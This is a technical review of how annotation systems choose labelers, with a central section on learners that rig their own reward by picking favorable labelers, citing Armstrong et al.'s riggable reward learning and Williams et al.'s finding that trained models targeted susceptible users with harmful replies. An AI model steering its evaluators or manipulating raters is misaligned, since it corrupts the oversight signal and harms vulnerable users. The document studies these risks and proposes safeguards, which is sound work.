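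The gains nearly vanished on the other two datasets. One had tweets labeled for moral content by about four people each, and the other had social media comments rated for hate speech by about three. On the tweets about care, choosing labelers saved at most 5.6% of the labels, less than the 12.7% saved by uncertainty sampling with everyone's answers. On ratings of whether a comment was dehumanizing, both approaches saved about 60%. These experiments also replayed old labels, so a rule could only choose among the three or four people who had already labeled each item. Van der Meer and colleagues think this probably explains the weak results, and a live system with a larger pool might do better.

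### One true label per group

*Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* criticizes both methods for treating all variation as genuine, while most other work treats all of it as noise. It proposes no algorithm of its own for separating the two. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, offer one for labels already collected. Their model gives each item a separate true label for each group of labelers. If labeler $j$ belongs to group $k$, the probability of answer $a$ on item $i$ is

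$$P(A_{ij} = a) = \theta_j\,\mathbf{1}[T_{ik} = a] + (1-\theta_j)\,\xi_j(a).$$

$T_{ik}$ is the group's label for the item, and $\theta_j$ is the probability that the labeler does the task properly. Otherwise the labeler answers out of habit, choosing a label with probabilities $\xi_j$. MACE works the same way but allows only one true label per item, shared by all labelers.

Ivey and colleagues simulated 150 labelers, 80% in one group and 20% in another, and collected five labels for each of 500 items. As the groups disagreed on more items, majority voting, MACE, Dawid and Skene's method and two other methods lost more of the minority's labels. NUTMEG recovered most of them with little loss of accuracy for the majority. Its estimates of how carefully labelers worked correlated with the true values at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

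Recovering a minority's view took many more labels when the minority was small. Five labels per item were enough to recover the view of a 30% minority 92% of the time, but a 10% minority would have required more than 15. The simulation assigned labelers at random, so with five labels per item and a 10% minority, about $0.9^5 = 59\%$ of items had no minority label. Even with 15 labels, 21% would have had none. A routing rule that deliberately sent each item to a few minority members would avoid this problem with far fewer labels.

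On real ratings, models trained on NUTMEG's labels were better at predicting how different groups judged politeness, but not significantly better for offensiveness. Ivey and colleagues suggest that the disagreement about offensiveness didn't follow demographic lines. Their model also assumes that careful members of a group all agree. In the jokes example, it would take "no" as the mocked group's true label and treat the group's five yes-labelers as careless, which repeats the conformity problem within the group.

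### When disagreement is carelessness or ignorance

A good argument against protecting every dissenting label is that some come from spammers, whose answers don't reflect their views. About 15% of the labelers in DICES-350 and 19% in the survey were spammers. If 15% of a pool always clicks yes and the rest split 70/30 in favor of yes, random routing records $0.85 \times 0.70 + 0.15 = 74.5\%$ yes. If the spammers always click no, it records 59.5% yes. Wang and Plank's rule for choosing individuals could do worse than random routing here, because people who click at random are the hardest to predict.

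Ignorance is harder to deal with than spam. A labeler who doesn't know that a word is a slur may honestly and consistently call a post harmless, then change their mind once somebody explains it. Calling a task subjective doesn't settle how much of the disagreement comes from differing views. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* points out that people reason in a circle when they infer that a task is subjective because labelers disagree, then accept the disagreement because the task is subjective. Avoiding this takes evidence other than agreement on the contested items.

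### Repeat questions

A labeler with a settled view should give the same answer when asked about the same item twice. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, proposed combining this check with agreement between labelers. If labelers disagree with one another but each stays consistent, their views probably differ. If they also contradict themselves, the item may be ambiguous or the labelers may have done poor work.

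The researchers had 16 crowd workers label 200 items from four language tasks, then label them again two weeks later. All the items were chosen because earlier labelers had disagreed about them. The workers matched their own earlier answers 74.2% of the time and one another's 66.7% of the time. On a yes-no question, someone with a fixed opinion who gives the wrong answer by mistake 15% of the time would match their own earlier answer about 74.5% of the time, since $0.85^2 + 0.15^2 \approx 0.745$. A single changed answer is therefore weak evidence against a labeler.

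The attempt to validate the test failed. Two experts sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones, but these categories didn't explain the agreement rates ($p = 0.26$). Chance-corrected agreement between the experts was only 0.02 to 0.47, depending on the task. The sample was small, so a larger study might find a relationship.

Repeat questions also miss an important kind of spammer, the person who gives the same answer every time and so passes a consistency test. Fleisig and colleagues found that most spammers' answers looked like everyone else's, and that the identifiable ones tended to repeat a single answer. Conscientious people can also fail a consistency test. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two labelers scored 250 texts for subjectivity a second time. Their new scores agreed more closely with each other (a correlation of 0.678) than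 with their own earlier scores, perhaps because both had come to understand the task similarly.

### Gold items and stated reasons

Contested tasks usually include some items that labelers agree on. Labelers on both sides would reject a joke that contains a death threat, so a learner can use such items as gold items and judge labelers by those alone. Fleisig and colleagues recommend such test questions, along with records such as time spent on the task.

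The gold items need a balanced mix of correct answers. In both of Wang and Plank's datasets, about 15% of the labels marked a text as hateful. If 20 gold items had the same proportion, a labeler who always answers "not hateful" would get 17 right, compared with 10 if the items were evenly split. Even balanced gold items mainly test attention, because items that nobody disputes tend to be easy. A labeler who recognizes a death threat may still not know an obscure slur.

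Asking labelers for their reasons can reveal that kind of ignorance. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had labelers decide whether one sentence follows from another and explain each label. The labelers then judged whether each pair of label and explanation was valid, so a minority label could be kept if its explanation was judged valid. GPT-4 was the best of the automatic methods the researchers tested for finding errors, but it did worse than people.

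Writing an explanation takes longer than clicking a label, and explanations are hard to classify. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) found that in about 13% of cases people who gave the same label had understood the text differently, so a labeler can misread the text and still agree with others. When its researchers sorted the reasons for disagreement into categories, their choices matched those of an earlier study poorly (0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement). If other labelers judge the explanations, a majority that rejects a minority's answers may reject its reasons too.

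## Learners that gain from a particular answer

A delivery robot that is still learning whether residents mind it crossing their lawns gains from hearing "go ahead", whether or not most residents would say so, because it can then take shortcuts and make more deliveries. A program that sorts product reviews is no better off if a review turns out to be positive.

Let $y$ be the true label and $\hat y$ the label that the learner records. A learner rewarded for accuracy earns $\mathbf{1}[\hat y = y]$, which is 1 if the recorded label is right and 0 if it is wrong. The robot earns $V(\hat y)$, which is the most it can collect while following the recorded rule and does not depend on $y$.

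An accuracy reward can also favor one answer if accuracy is measured on the labels the learner has collected. Labelers A and B, described earlier, are both 78% accurate, but A says yes to 70% of the items and B says yes to 46% of the same items. A classifier that can't tell those items apart can score 70% on A's labels by always predicting yes, but at most 54% on B's, by always predicting no. The learner therefore gains from asking A, even though the reward wasn't designed to favor "yes".

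### The child who can ask either parent

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, studied systems that learn a goal while pursuing it. Their main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1, because they assume banking is the easier goal.

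A child asks a parent which career to pursue, and the parent's answer determines what counts as success. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", asking the mother is worth 10 and asking the father is worth 1. The child then learns nothing from the answer and can choose a career by choosing which parent to ask.

An environment $\mu$ fixes what each parent would say, and a prior $\xi$ gives the probability of each environment. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, such as whom to ask. The record of actions and answers so far is $h_m$, and the complete record is $h_n$. Given a complete record, the learning process $\rho$ assigns each possible goal $R$ a probability $P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$.

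A learning process is **unriggable** if the learner's choices can't change the goal it should expect to end up with. At every point $h_m$, the average

$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\,\sum_R P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\,R$$

must be the same for every policy $\pi$. The inner sum is a weighted mix of goals, such as half banker and half doctor. If some choice of policy changes the average, the process is **riggable**.

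A process is **uninfluenceable** if the goal depends only on facts about the environment, which the learner can discover but not change. There must be a fixed rule $\eta$ that assigns goals to environments, such that

$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi).$$

The learner then only updates its beliefs about which environment it is in. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse isn't true. Which term applies to the child depends on what the parents are likely to say.

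| What the child expects | "Banker" if asking the mother | "Banker" if asking the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother says "banker", the father says "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

In the middle row, the choice of parent doesn't change the odds, but it can still change the result. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child concludes "banker" after asking the mother and "doctor" after asking the father, so a fixed rule $\eta$ would have to assign both answers to this environment, which no rule can do.

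Suppose the child must ask exactly one parent. Let $p_{BD}$ be the probability that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", and $p_{DB}$ the probability of the reverse. Asking the mother instead of the father changes the chance of hearing "banker" by $p_{BD} - p_{DB}$. The process is unriggable if the two probabilities are equal, and uninfluenceable only if both are zero.

Of the learners described earlier, the one that records each answer as the truth is riggable when it can choose between labelers A and B, because the expected share of yeses depends on that choice. The learner that starts from correct beliefs and weighs each answer by the labeler's true confusion matrix is uninfluenceable, so its average belief stayed at 60% with either labeler.

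### What unriggable processes still allow

Unriggable processes are safer, but a learner can sometimes manipulate them. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent about to play chess. A coin toss decides whether it plays white or black, and it normally earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the goals so that it earns the point if the other side wins. Each color still has a 50% chance of being the one it wants to win, so the process is unriggable. The agent will swap them anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

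The delivery robot could do something similar. Suppose one resident allows it to cross the lawns on busy days and forbids it on quiet ones, while another does the reverse. Half of all days are busy, and the robot must choose whom to ask before it knows whether the day will be busy. Each resident would give permission half the time, but the first would give it on busy days, when shortcuts are most useful.

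Riggable processes can lead to worse behavior. Suppose the child loses 1 point under either goal by asking the mother. The child still asks her, because the remaining 9 points are more than the 1 point available after asking the father. Yet asking her is worse under either goal, because a banker gets 9 instead of 10 and a doctor gets 0 instead of 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never makes a choice that is worse under every goal. They also prove that for every riggable process, some reassignment of the rewards leads the best policy to make such a choice.

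### Results in the gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues tested these ideas in a small grid. The agent starts with money one square to the north, a stethoscope one square to the south, the father one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. Taking the money earns 10 if the goal is banking, taking the stethoscope earns 1 if the goal is medicine, and each move subtracts 0.1. If the agent asks neither parent, its goal remains an even mix of the two, so the money is worth 5.

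The standard agent adopts the answer of the first parent it asks. For comparison, a second agent treats whatever the mother would say as correct, whether or not anyone asks her. The researchers trained each agent 1,000 times by trial and error, and the table gives the rewards of the best policies. The "true" reward counts the mother's answer as the correct goal.

| What the agents expect | Standard agent's behavior | Its own reward count | Its true reward | Comparison agent |
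|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent makes four extra moves to get an answer it could already predict. Its learning process counts only answers it has received, so it has to receive the answer "banker" before the money is worth the full 10. A labeling system might similarly pay a labeler who is certain to say yes, just to have the yes on record.

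In the second row, the agent refuses to ask either parent. Both would say "doctor", and after hearing that from the nearer one, the agent could earn at most 0.7. If it asks neither, it keeps its mixed goal and scores 4.9 under that goal. The process is riggable even though the parents agree, because not asking leads to a different expected goal from asking. Similarly, a learner choosing labelers might leave an item unlabeled because it expects an unwelcome answer.

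In the third row, the agent asks the father because he is closer. Going to the father and then to the money or stethoscope takes three moves, while going by way of the mother takes five, a difference of 0.2 points. The parents disagree half the time, and the agent then pursues the wrong goal and ends with −0.3. Its average true reward is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 5.2 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times (-0.3) = 2.45.$$

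Price steers the result here because the agent records whatever the cheaper parent says. Neither career becomes more likely, though, because each parent says "banker" half the time. Checking the overall share of "banker" answers would not detect this, even though half the agents would be pursuing a goal the mother would reject.

### Fixing what the answer would have been

The comparison agent illustrates a remedy that works for any learning process. The designer picks a default policy $\pi_0$ and defines the correct goal as the one the default would have led to:

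$$P(R \mid \eta, \mu) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi_0, \mu)\,P(R \mid h_n, \rho).$$

In the grid, the default was to walk straight to the mother. Armstrong and colleagues compare this to an envelope containing the agent's instructions. An agent that must follow whatever the envelope contains in an hour can write the instructions itself. It gains nothing by doing so if it must instead follow what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on.

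The remedy still lets the agent use labelers that are easier to reach, but only as evidence about the default labeler's answer. When the parents always agree, the agent asks the father, since his answer reveals the mother's. When their answers are unrelated, it walks to the mother. Between these extremes, with the rewards and distances in the grid, asking the father instead of the mother is better only if he agrees with her more than about 96% of the time.

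This remedy works only if the designer chooses a sensible default in advance. If the default were to ask the father, the correct goal in the first row of the table would be medicine instead of banking. The remedy prevents the learner from choosing whose answer counts, but it does not justify preferring the mother's. The learner also has to predict what the default would have produced. The agents in the grid had correct probabilities for every combination of answers, but a real system would have to estimate them.

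The instruction must also be precise. Armstrong and colleagues say that "asking" and "parent" would need definitions, and they leave how to define them as an unsolved problem. They add that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designer has to settle most of this beforehand.

An algebraic method makes the learning process unriggable by adding a correction to the goal after each action, so that no choice changes the expected result. However, it can produce strange goals. In one example, the corrected goal is $\tfrac{3}{2}R - \tfrac{1}{2}R'$, which rewards the agent for doing badly at $R'$.

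### When a reliability rule becomes a channel for steering

A rule that admits only reliable labelers doesn't by itself prevent this kind of manipulation. A learner can use such a rule to steer toward the answer it gains from when four conditions hold:

1. Several labelers pass the rule.
2. Their expected answers differ.
3. The learner can predict the difference.
4. The learner's objective rewards one of the answers.

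Suppose labelers A and B again label items of which 60% are truly yes, and the learner receives a reward of 10 for each item it records as a yes and 1 for each no. It then expects $0.70 \times 10 + 0.30 \times 1 = 7.3$ per item from A and 5.14 from B. Both labelers are 78% accurate, so a rule based on accuracy would allow the learner to send every item to A. The table shows what happens when one condition at a time no longer holds.

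| Condition removed | Example | Average share of "yes" labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | The learner always asks A | 70% |
| Several labelers pass | Only B passes | 46% |
| Their expected answers differ | Both labelers err equally often in each direction | 60% |
| The learner can predict the difference | The labelers are anonymous, so it picks at random | 58% |
| The objective rewards one answer | It tosses a coin between A and B | 58% |

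Removing a condition leaves the learner unable to steer or with no reason to, but the labels can still be wrong. If only B passes, B's errors leave too few yeses in the record, and if only A passes, the record has too many.

A stricter rule lets fewer labelers pass. It also leaves the learner less room to steer, because very accurate labelers can't differ much in their answers. But it only helps if the learner can't affect the scores. A learner that rates labelers by how well they agree with its own predictions could disqualify B.

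The second condition is about expected answers given everything the learner knows when it chooses, so equal overall yes rates aren't enough to rule out steering. A batch might have equal numbers of medical and financial items, where half of each are true yeses. Labeler C says yes to 70% of the medical items and 30% of the financial ones, and labeler D does the reverse. If each labeler gives only false yeses or only false noes on each topic, both are 80% accurate on both topics, and both say yes to half the batch. A learner that sees the topics can send the medical items to C and the financial ones to D, and record yes for 70% of the batch.

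Anonymity removes the third condition only if the learner can't link a labeler's answers across questions. If A and B keep fixed ID numbers, the learner can soon tell from their answers how they differ. After 20 answers from each, there is a more than 90% chance that A has said yes more often than B. Even without an explicit model of either person, a bandit method that counted each "yes" as a reward would come to favor A.

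The process is still riggable without the fourth condition, because riggability depends on whether the learner's choices change the expected conclusion, not on which conclusion earns more reward. A learner rewarded only for accuracy has no reason to prefer A to B, but if A charged slightly less, the learner would still send A every item. It could also still influence the conclusion through its choice of labeler if someone later changed its rewards.

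### A learner with a stake and a fixed goal

A learner can have a stake in the answer but no reason to distort it, if its reward depends on the truth rather than on what it has recorded. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* describes a learner like this, which faces a set of options that produce items of unknown value and several teachers who can compare the items. At each step, the learner either picks an option and earns the value of the item it produces, without seeing that value, or pays a teacher to say which of two items is better.

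In the paper's main example, the learner recommends AI conferences to a student. The learner doesn't know that application papers are worth 8 to this student, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1. The best conference averages 6.6 per paper, and the worst, which publishes mostly theory, averages 3.2. If the learner wrongly came to believe that theory papers were valuable, it would recommend the worst conference and earn less, so it has no reason to seek out a teacher who likes theory.

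The learner assigns probabilities to the possible values and updates them by Bayes' rule, using a model of how often each teacher errs. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, this process is uninfluenceable if the model is correct, because the values are fixed facts that the learner's questions can't change. The learner decides what to do next by simulating many sequences of future questions and recommendations, then weighing the expected gain from better decisions against the teachers' fees.

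The child's choice shows how this differs from rigging. If the parents always agree and either answer is equally likely, taking the money without asking is worth 5 on average, before the penalty for moving. Asking first is worth $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 10 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 = 5.5$, because the child can switch to medicine if that is the right goal. The information is therefore worth 0.5, while asking the father reduces the reward by only 0.2. A learner with a fixed goal would skip the question if the penalty for asking exceeded 0.5 or the answer was already certain, but never because the likely answer was unfavorable.

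The paper compared this planner with simpler methods that mixed questions and recommendations at random for 50, 100 or 200 steps, then settled on one conference. Over 20 tasks with 25 runs each, the planner earned the most and estimated the papers' values most accurately. When the planner could choose when to ask but not whom to ask, it usually failed to identify the best conference.

A second test simulated a COVID-19 vaccine trial. The "teachers" were symptom surveys, antigen tests and laboratory tests, with costs based on real prices. A method that gave out treatments at random and had no way to test anyone earned slightly more than the planner, probably because it avoided the testing fees. Unlike the planner, it never found out which vaccine worked best, so a learner can score well without finding the right answer.

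The protection depends on the assumption that all the teachers share the same values and differ only in price and in rationality, the parameter $\beta$ from earlier. If one professor in the conference example really preferred theory papers, and the learner rated that professor as highly rational, the learner would treat the professor's taste as a fact about the student, and its conclusions would depend on which professor it asked.

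The paper's method for estimating rationality doesn't remove this risk. If a teacher picks the worse of two items with probability $P$, the estimate is $\hat\beta = \ln(1/P - 1)$, up to a common scale. For a teacher who picks the worse item 27% of the time, the estimate is about 1. Someone has to know which item is worse, so the method needs the equivalent of a gold item. It also can't distinguish a mistake from a difference in taste.

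The paper warns that rationality estimates could correlate with seniority, education or cultural background. A learner with biased estimates could ask some groups too rarely and miss important perspectives, even if it isn't rewarded for a particular answer.

### How much the choice of model can change a conclusion

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used real data to examine how much power a choice among labelers gives to social scientists who label texts with language models and want a certain result. They repeated 37 labeling tasks from published work with 18 models and five to seven prompts per task. They then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones.

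For each hypothesis, they compared the conclusion from the models' labels with the one from human labels. The table shows how often at least one combination of model and prompt produced each kind of error.

| Error | Share of hypotheses where it was possible |
|---|---|
| Finding a significant difference where the human labels showed none | 94.4% |
| Missing a difference that the human labels showed | 98.1% |
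| Finding a significant difference in the opposite direction | 68.3% |

Allowing only the seven best models reduced the first two figures to 69.7% and 68.1%. This situation is close to the first condition above, because several labelers meet a reasonable quality standard but still support different conclusions.

The figures in the table partly reflect the number of attempts. Each hypothesis had at least 90 combinations of model and prompt, and 90 independent tests at the usual 5% level would produce at least one false positive 99% of the time. These tests used the same texts, so they weren't independent. The results for single combinations are more informative, and they show that the models' errors don't behave like random noise. Depending on the model, an average combination found a false difference in 26% to 33% of the cases where the human labels showed none, compared with 8% for labels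 assigned at random.

On one task, Baumann and colleagues found labels with an F1 score of 93% that still led to wrong conclusions about half the time. A few errors can change a comparison between two groups if most of them are in one group.

The study calculated what a biased researcher could achieve, but nobody in it had a stake in the results. Such a researcher could label everything with every model, then keep the conclusion they preferred. A learner that must choose a labeler before seeing the answers is less able to get the result it wants, because it has to predict which labeler will help. The study also removed texts on which human labelers disagreed, so it doesn't cover contested items. Its strongest models, such as GPT-4o, are now old, and newer ones may do better.

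### Behaving differently toward susceptible raters

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence that training can teach a model to exploit differences between raters. The researchers trained language models to get positive ratings from simulated users. Some users rated harmful replies well, such as encouragement of something dangerous, while others rated them badly.

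The models learned to use background information in the conversation to tell the two groups apart. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, a model learned to give them harmful replies while behaving appropriately with nearly everyone else. In that case, its scores on standard tests of flattery and toxicity were no different from before training. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data often helped, but in one setting it led to subtler manipulation.

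The models learned to look for susceptible users just from being rewarded for good ratings, which suggests that the third and fourth conditions can arise together in ordinary training. But they adapted their behavior to whichever user they were given instead of choosing their raters, and all the users were simulated.

Williams and colleagues note that paid labelers are harder to target because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate it. A learner that routes questions by reliability lacks this safeguard, because it needs a record of each labeler's past answers to estimate their accuracy. The same record shows which answers each labeler tends to give.

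### Learners that pick their own evaluators

No published test from 2026 or earlier appears to let a learner that gains from a particular answer choose who evaluates it. Several systems come close. *LASeR* (2024) trains a language model with several reward models, which are programs that score its replies, and uses a bandit method to choose which one scores each example or batch. *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (2025) also uses a bandit method, choosing one reward model for each pair of replies and refining its choices from rewards received during training.

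In both systems, a separate routing method, not the language model being trained, chooses the reward model. This separation would offer little protection if the router's reward rose with the language model's scores, because the router would then gain from choosing lenient reward models.

*Who Should Verify?* (2026) studies which model should review another model's answer. In one test, four models each answered the same 2,000 multiple-choice questions, and the other three reviewed each answer, for 24,000 reviews in total. Since every model reviewed all the others, none could choose a favorable reviewer.

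AI research agents are probably the closest case. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), the agents could get feedback on their draft papers from several AI reviewers, and the most lenient one recommended accepting early drafts. Human experts rejected both finished papers. But the agents gave the most serious criticisms about the same weight as minor ones, which could explain the rejections even if the agents didn't favor the lenient reviewer.

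A direct test would let a learner choose among labelers who are equally accurate but lean toward different answers, and would vary only whether one answer gives the learner a higher reward. If the learner more often chose labelers who lean toward that answer when it earned the higher reward, the difference would measure the reward's effect on its choice. Comparing the share of answers that favor the learner with the truth would not isolate this effect, because labelers' prices and ordinary labeling errors can also change that share.

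## Safeguards against steering through the choice of labeler

A designer can make steering harder without knowing whether a learner is steering. Some safeguards take decisions away from the learner, while others let it choose and then measure or correct how its choices affect the labels.

### Decisions to make before labeling starts

The designer should first write down whose answers the labels are meant to represent, since a majority, a full distribution and a named group can each be a reasonable target. Fixing the target in advance prevents anyone from collecting the labels first and then picking whichever population they match. Armstrong and colleagues' remedy, which defines the correct goal by a default policy, also depends on a decision made in advance. Stating a target is easy, but it has no effect if the pool contains few people from the named population.

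Someone other than the learner should choose the gold items, because the mix of yes and no items can determine which labelers pass. Labelers A and B from earlier are both 78% accurate when 60% of items are yeses. A recognises 90% of yeses and 60% of noes, while B recognises 70% of yeses and 90% of noes. On a gold set with 80% yeses, A scores 84% and B scores 74%. With 20% yeses, A scores 66% and B scores 86%. If the pass mark were 80%, a learner that picked the gold items could disqualify either one.

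A system that chooses its own labelers could also test a favored labeler repeatedly. A labeler who is 70% accurate has a 24% chance of getting at least 16 of 20 gold items (items with known answers) right, and a 56% chance of doing so at least once in three tests. The person who picks the gold items should therefore also limit retests. The main drawback is that this takes many gold items, because small tests measure accuracy imprecisely. Gold items also can't settle contested questions, and they stop working if labelers learn to recognise them.

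Fixing labelers' accuracy scores before the learner can predict the answers to a new batch stops it from rating labelers by how well they agree with its own predictions. OLAS, which sends the most uncertain items to the most accurate labelers, can work this way because Ahadi and colleagues treat accuracies as given numbers estimated from historical data. However, fixed scores don't reflect later fatigue or improvement, so someone has to retest labelers on a schedule. If the historical scores came from agreement with an earlier version of the model, fixing them also preserves that version's bias.

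### Using both error rates

Fixed scores still don't separate A from B if each labeler has only one. With a full confusion matrix, the learner can correct the share of yeses for each labeler's errors. If $s$ is the share of "yes" answers, $\alpha$ the labeler's chance of recognising a yes and $\beta$ the chance of recognising a no, the true share is

$$r = \frac{s-(1-\beta)}{\alpha+\beta-1}.$$

A says yes to 70% of the items, which gives $(0.70-0.40)/0.50 = 60\%$. B says yes to 46%, which also gives $(0.46-0.10)/0.60 = 60\%$, so the choice between them no longer affects the estimate.

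This correction works only if the matrices are right. If a small test put A's chance of recognising a no at 70% instead of 60%, the corrected share would be 67%. Measuring one rate of about 80% to within 10 points takes about 62 gold items. The fairness method in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* needs a separate matrix for each group of items, so two labels and two groups require about 250 gold items per labeler. Even correct matrices don't prevent steering if the learner records its beliefs as yes or no. The matrices also have no meaning for contested items.

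### Random choice among equals

When the rule can't distinguish two labelers, choosing one at random keeps price and agreement with the model from deciding between them. If A charges 1 and B charges 1.50, the average price is 1.25, compared with 1 for always choosing A. The designer also has to define a tie in advance, for instance as a difference smaller than the error bars. Otherwise, the learner could narrow the definition until it includes only the labeler it would have picked anyway.

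Choosing labelers at random reproduces any bias in the pool. If the qualified pool has nine labelers like A and one like B, 68% of the recorded labels will be yes when the correct label is yes for 60% of the items.

Ordinary random draws can also be uneven. *ALANNO* (2022), which describes an annotation tool, found that some combinations of annotators came up more often than others. If ten labelers were paired at random on 450 items, each of the 45 possible pairs would share 10 items on average, with a standard deviation of about 3. The tool instead uses a Sobol sequence, a list of numbers designed to cover the possibilities evenly. But when it combines the answers, it weights annotators by how often they matched the majority, so dissenters still lose influence.

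### Weighting answers by the chance of selection

The router, the part of the system that applies the routing rule, may give some labelers a higher chance of selection than others, as long as it chooses at random and records every labeler's chance. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) represents these chances as a matrix in which $q_{ij}$ is the probability that worker $i$ receives item $j$. Inverse-probability weighting then divides each answer by the probability that its labeler would receive that item.

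Suppose two labelers share 1,000 contested items, and one has a 90% chance of receiving each item. This labeler receives 900 and always says yes. The other receives 100 and always says no. The raw share of yes is 90%, but the weighted counts are

$$\text{yes: } \frac{900}{0.9} = 1{,}000, \qquad \text{no: } \frac{100}{0.1} = 1{,}000.$$

The weighted share is 50%, the same as if the two labelers had split the items evenly. The weighting uses the first labeler's 900 answers to estimate how that labeler would have answered on all 1,000 items, and uses the second labeler's 100 answers in the same way.

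The target split may be uneven. If the labelers represent 70% and 30% of the target population, the learner multiplies their counts by 0.7 and 0.3 and gets 70% yes. The weights correct for how often the router used each labeler, but they don't show which labeler is right.

The router must give every labeler a nonzero chance of being asked. If it never asks one of them, reweighting the collected labels cannot recover that labeler's missing answers. A rule that maximises expected accuracy will usually send every item to one labeler, so the designer has to set a minimum probability for each. If one labeler is 90% accurate and the other is 70% accurate, sending 5% of the items to the weaker one lowers expected accuracy from 90% to 89%.

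When weighting labels, the learner also has to use the selection probability that applied when it made each choice. Suppose both labelers would say yes to 80% of 1,000 items in January and 20% of 1,000 in February, while one labeler's probability of selection falls from 50% to 10%. Weights based on each month's probabilities correctly give 50% yes for the two months together, while weights based on each labeler's average probability give 56%.

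The price of weighting is higher variance. In the example with 1,000 contested items, each "no" counts nine times as much as each "yes". If the random draw had sent the second labeler 90 items instead of 100, the weighted share would have been 53%. A standard measure of the loss is the effective number of labels,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of answer $i$. For two labelers who always disagree and 1,000 answers, it works out as follows.

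| Chance of asking the second labeler | Effective number of labels | 95% margin on the share of yes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 3 points |
| 10% | 360 | 5 points |
| 1% | 40 | 16 points |

Researchers developed similar weights for the choice of items. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) notes that when a learner's selection probabilities are known, the bias in its selection is also known exactly, though correcting it adds variance. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* gives two unbiased estimates of a model's loss, and the second distributes the weights differently to reduce variance.

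Removing this bias doesn't always improve the trained model. Active learning picks difficult items, which makes the loss look too high, while overfitting makes it look too low. *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (2021) explains that the two errors can partly cancel, so correcting only one may not help. Weighting is therefore easier to justify for reporting a share of answers than for training a model.

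### Weighted sampling across age groups

Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, used recorded probabilities to estimate each group's average rating of texts. A language model rates every text, and a limited number of human ratings correct its errors.

The method first collects some human ratings uniformly at random. It then uses people's demographic details to predict where the language model will differ most from them, and samples more ratings there. Mixing in some uniform sampling keeps every sampling probability above zero, and inverse-probability weighting corrects the estimates for the uneven sampling.

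The researchers compared this with uniform sampling on politeness and offensiveness ratings, using 200 human ratings in each of 20 trials. The table shows the average error in percentage points, with GPT-5.2 as the language model.

| Task and sampling | All age groups | Ages 50 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness, uniform | 6.35 | 13.63 |
| Politeness, targeted | 7.10 | 11.23 |
| Offensiveness, uniform | 3.86 | 5.64 |
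| Offensiveness, targeted | 6.04 | 5.24 |

Targeted sampling improved the estimates for the oldest group, which the language model predicted worst, but increased the average error. Uniform sampling therefore looks like the better default unless a particular group matters most. The language model alone did about as well on average as either method for politeness, but was much less dependable for offensiveness. Its confidence intervals there contained the right value only 12% of the time when it was given no example ratings, compared with 95% for both methods.

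### Auditing a router with 200 random items

An audit can show how much a router is changing the labels. Suppose a batch has 1,000 items. Before routing begins, the auditor picks 200 at random and sends each to a labeler drawn uniformly at random from the pool. The router handles the other 800. Labelers answer yes on 51% of the audited items and 96% of the routed items.

The 95% margin on the audited share is

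$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.51 \times 0.49}{200}} \approx 0.07.$$

The gap is 45 points, also with a margin of about 7. Items were sent to the router at random, so the two sets should be alike apart from who answered. The gap is strong evidence that routing raised the share of yes answers, but it doesn't show whether the extra ones are mistakes or whether anyone intended them.

To check whether the router has selected better-informed labelers or ones who favor "yes", the auditor can add gold items to both sets, including many whose correct answer is yes and many whose correct answer is no. The table shows average results in two cases, either of which would produce 51% and 96%. In the first, "yes" means harmful, 98% of the items are posts containing an obscure slur, and the router has selected the few labelers who know the word. In the second, the correct answer is yes for half the items, and the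 router has selected labelers who say yes to nearly everything.

| Case | Gold items | Routed labelers right | Random labelers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better labelers | True yeses | 98% | 52% |
| Better labelers | True noes | 95% | 95% |
| Steering | True yeses | 99% | 86% |
| Steering | True noes | 7% | 84% |

The gold items whose correct answer is "no" distinguish the two cases. On the "yes" items alone, the routed labelers look better in both. Ten "no" items would be enough to tell 7% from 95%, but detecting weaker steering takes more.

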